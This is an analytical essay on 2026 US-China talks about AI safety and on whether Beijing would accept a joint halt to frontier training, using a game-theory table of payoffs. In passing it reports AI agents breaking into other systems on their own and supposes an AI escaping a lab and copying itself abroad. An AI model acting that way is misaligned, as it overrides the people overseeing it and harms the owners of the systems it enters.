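Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control at both of his autumn meetings with President Trump. At the White House in September, he urged safeguards to that end while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. Xi did not say how to achieve this, so a government that thinks its own laboratories have AI under control could agree with him and still speed up development.

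China's Foreign Ministry wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun also called talks with Washington an "important pathway", according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang announced in Shanghai in July 2025. It would be based there, coordinate rules, and help developing countries build and use AI. That makes it better suited to spreading AI than to restraining it. The United States would also be unlikely to accept limits from a body based in China.

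China's Foreign Ministry and Global Times both rejected Amodei's September proposal. Their reaction is weaker evidence against a Chinese slowdown than it seems, because the proposal combined US restraint with measures to keep China behind. Beijing could reject that and still consider a proposal that treated the two countries alike.

State Security Minister Chen Yixin, whose ministry runs China's main civilian intelligence service, published an article on AI risks the same month, so concern about AI extends beyond technical committees. But a security minister has reason to worry about foreign AI as well as AI that nobody controls, and the obvious way to counter foreign AI is to build better Chinese AI.

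State media have been more specific about what China wants to discuss. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, set out three subjects for the November talks in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The first is how to define a major risk or a serious loss of control. The second is which incidents governments must report, how quickly, and what happens if they fail to. The third is how to bring more countries into the discussion. None of this would limit training, though a shared definition of "serious loss of control" would help anyone who later wanted a limit.

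Some Chinese scientists go much further. In March 2024, several of them, including Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and former Baidu president Ya-Qin Zhang, met Western colleagues in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In a joint statement, they said that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. A government that enforced this strictly would have to restrict recursive self-improvement.

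Chinese and American security experts also meet regularly. More than 30 of them met in Dubai in November 2025 to work on a system for grading AI risks and on what each side means by "loss of control", according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). The Chinese participants in such meetings can pass ideas to their government, but they don't decide its policy. They are independent only by Chinese standards, since most of them work at state universities.

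### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The US and China first held formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They reached very limited consensus and no agreement, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that the two sides had come to discuss different things. The Americans brought technical experts to talk about extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted US export controls lifted.

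After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the governments agreed to try talks again. Bessent wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors" such as terrorists, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). A source told Quartz (2026) that China wanted technical talks this time rather than political ones, which would be a change from its approach in Geneva.

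The first new round took place in September as part of the trade negotiations, as the Commerce Ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired it and also lead the trade negotiations, so Beijing can easily raise chips whenever Washington raises safety.

Days later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue the dialogue in November. Trump wanted to call the subject "super intelligence", and China's Foreign Ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

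The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure by themselves, as OpenAI's agents have done with other systems, Washington would need to convince Beijing quickly that it had not ordered an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would do that today. An investor quoted in the same article asks what would count as an incident under the agreement, and who would answer at each end.

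Before the November meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese business publication Caixin on 24 November, wanted the talks to move on to what developers must do before they release a system. Such common rules could delay releases in both countries, but laboratories could keep training models in the meantime.

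The meeting produced announcements that are hard to reconcile. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. The next day, back in Washington, he said he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details about the guardrails or when the governments would negotiate them.

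Bessent described a more definite result, an agreement between the leaders that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems. Xi had made a narrower promise to President Biden in 2024, that humans would control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how it would check compliance with the new understanding, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they have not settled which operations count as major.

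The leaders' meeting was separate from the formal AI dialogue, which the two governments had set for 27 November, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. Neither government seems to have announced by early December that the dialogue took place, so officials may have met quietly or postponed the talks. There is no public sign of an agreement to limit AI development. Before the leaders met, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times.

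### General AI or AI in every factory

How much China would lose from a halt depends on what it wants from AI. One view is that China is racing America to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Another is that its government mainly wants ordinary AI in as many factories, hospitals and offices as possible.

The best evidence for the second view is AI Plus, a programme that the State Council launched in August 2025. It covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. Its main targets are for adoption of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices, which should exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The programme sets no date for building AGI. In April 2025, Xi had told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leaders, that China's AI development should be strongly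 oriented towards applications.

The government's chip policy supports this interpretation. Beijing told companies to hold off buying Nvidia's H200, although the chip would have helped them train better models. Bessent says Chinese companies have still ordered few. A government that expected the first country with superintelligence to dominate the world within two or three years would surely buy every chip it could get and worry about its own chip industry later. It would probably also have pooled its companies' chips by now.

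The laboratories have larger ambitions. Liang Wenfeng has described AGI as DeepSeek's goal since he founded the company in 2023, and for a long time he put research ahead of commercial products. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and the final aim was superintelligence. These statements deserve some scepticism because they attract staff and investors, but both companies have also spent heavily on frontier models.

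Officials have also shown some interest in AGI. The Politburo called for attention to it in April 2023, and the commerce ministry's draft export list treats the largest models as technology to protect. Beijing may also expect wide use of AI to lead to better models, since companies that earn money from it can pay for more research.

It seems most likely that the state is pursuing wide use of AI and the laboratories are pursuing AGI with its approval. If so, China could pause frontier training without giving up AI Plus, because factories can use existing models. Beijing would therefore lose less from a halt than people who speak of a race assume. But the laboratories would not stop on their own when American ones did. Beijing would have to order them to, and a government that sees AI mainly as a way to raise productivity has less reason to expect a catastrophe.

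### What Beijing would lose and gain

Beijing's best reason to refuse a joint halt is that it would preserve America's lead. China would stay about six months behind in models and much further behind in compute. America would also keep its chips, so a Chinese leader might reasonably worry that it would pull away again if the halt ended or collapsed.

Waiting may also improve China's position. Alibaba says it is training the next generation of Qwen on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's for its next flagship models, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". Both could be true, since a chip can be far worse than Nvidia's and still train a strong model. China is also adding electricity much faster than America. If its leaders expect to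 compete on equal terms in the 2030s, they have little reason to accept a permanent limit in 2026, though they might accept a temporary one.

Beijing also has reason to distrust an American proposal to slow down. The Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The day after the meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. On 4 December, Guo accused unnamed countries of creating a "technological iron curtain" through export controls. Beijing could easily see a proposal to slow down as another of these controls.

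Washington could make a joint halt more attractive to Beijing by relaxing its export controls on chips. The Carnegie Endowment argues against any such exchange of "chips for safety", and says the United States was right to reject one in 2024. The objection is strong if China offers only promises about safety, which the United States couldn't verify, but weaker if China agrees to stop training. Chips sold to China under a working halt would not immediately produce better models, but they would shorten the time China needed to overtake the United States if the halt failed.

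China has a reason to agree to a joint halt because it is behind. A halt would preserve the American lead but keep it from growing, and recursive self-improvement could make it grow very fast. If Xi's advisers came to believe that American laboratories were a year or two from automating their own research, they might consider a frozen gap of six months a good offer. China would also be giving up less than the United States, which would probably win the race if it continued.

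Beijing has reason to be cautious because an AI accident would harm China wherever it began. An AI system that escaped from a laboratory in California could copy itself to computers in Shanghai within minutes, and a pandemic made with the help of an open-weight Chinese model would reach China too. The Communist Party also has reason for caution because it tolerates no rival centre of power inside the country, and an AI system that its officials could not shut down would be such a rival.

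Some signs suggest that this concern is growing. China has begun to invest more in AI safety, according to the Carnegie Endowment, which mentions the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab. But China's official guidance on frontier risks still puts innovation first, and Beijing seems to regard loss of control as a problem to manage while development continues.

### Fear of the rival and fear of the technology

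A simple calculation shows how much China would have to fear a disaster before it chose to slow down. In it, China gains 10 points for taking the lead, loses 10 for falling far behind, and scores nothing if the gap stays the same. Each country loses 100 points in a disaster, whoever causes it. One country racing creates some chance of a disaster, which is one and a half times as high if both race, because each has less time for safety. If the chance is 5 percent when one country races, China's score for racing while America slows down is 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5.

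| United States | China | China's score if one racer creates a 5% risk | 15% risk | 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down | Slows down | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slows down | Races | +5 | −5 | −20 |
| Races | Slows down | −15 | −25 | −40 |
| Races | Races | −7.5 | −22.5 | −45 |

At a 5 percent risk, China does better by racing whatever America does. It scores 5 instead of 0 if America slows down, and −7.5 instead of −15 if America races. If America's scores follow the same pattern, both countries race and end up worse off than if both had slowed down, which is a prisoner's dilemma. An American halt would not persuade China to stop, because it would raise China's score from racing from −7.5 to 5.

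At a 15 percent risk, China's best choice is to do what America does. It prefers to slow down if America does, since winning the race is no longer worth the danger, but it still prefers to race if America is racing. At 30 percent, China should slow down even if America doesn't. With these scores, China's best choice changes at risks of 10 and 20 percent.

The scores are invented, and changing them moves both limits. If Beijing counts a frozen American lead as a loss of 3 points, it will join an American halt only when it thinks the risk is above 13 percent. If it counts a disaster as a loss of 1,000 points, because everyone would die, a risk of just over 1 percent is enough for it to join. Two governments that agree about the probability of a catastrophe could therefore choose differently because they disagree about how bad it would be.

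Both governments now act as if they were in the 5 percent column. A serious accident or convincing evidence from their own scientists could change that. Beijing would probably give more weight to a warning from Andrew Yao or a Chinese laboratory than to one from Amodei, whose company profits from Chinese weakness.

The calculation also assumes that both countries would face the choice at the same time. If America halted, Chinese developers would spend about the first year building models similar to ones America already had. This would add relatively little danger, so even a fairly frightened Chinese government might let them continue until they caught up. China would face the hard choice after that, when its next model would be more capable than any before it. A treaty would then no longer lock in an American lead, which would remove one of Beijing's main objections. But Washington would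 have to give up its lead to reach that point, and could not be sure that Beijing would then agree to stop.

Checking compliance matters most when the risk is in the middle range. Suppose America promises to halt but might secretly carry on. At a risk of 15 percent, China does better by slowing down if it thinks the chance of American cheating is below two in three. At 11 percent, it must think the chance is below about 18 percent. Inspections could persuade China to slow down in the second case. They would not help with a government that wanted to race anyway, and one frightened enough to stop alone would hardly need them.

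Beijing would have good reason to ask for proof, because training is hard to detect from outside a data centre. If Washington only announced a halt, Chinese intelligence would learn little from that about what was happening inside OpenAI or Google. Washington would have the same problem with Chinese companies, including those that train abroad. To reassure each other, the two governments would have to count their chips and let outsiders see how the largest data centres use them. They have promised to report incidents to each other but have not yet publicly defined what counts as one.
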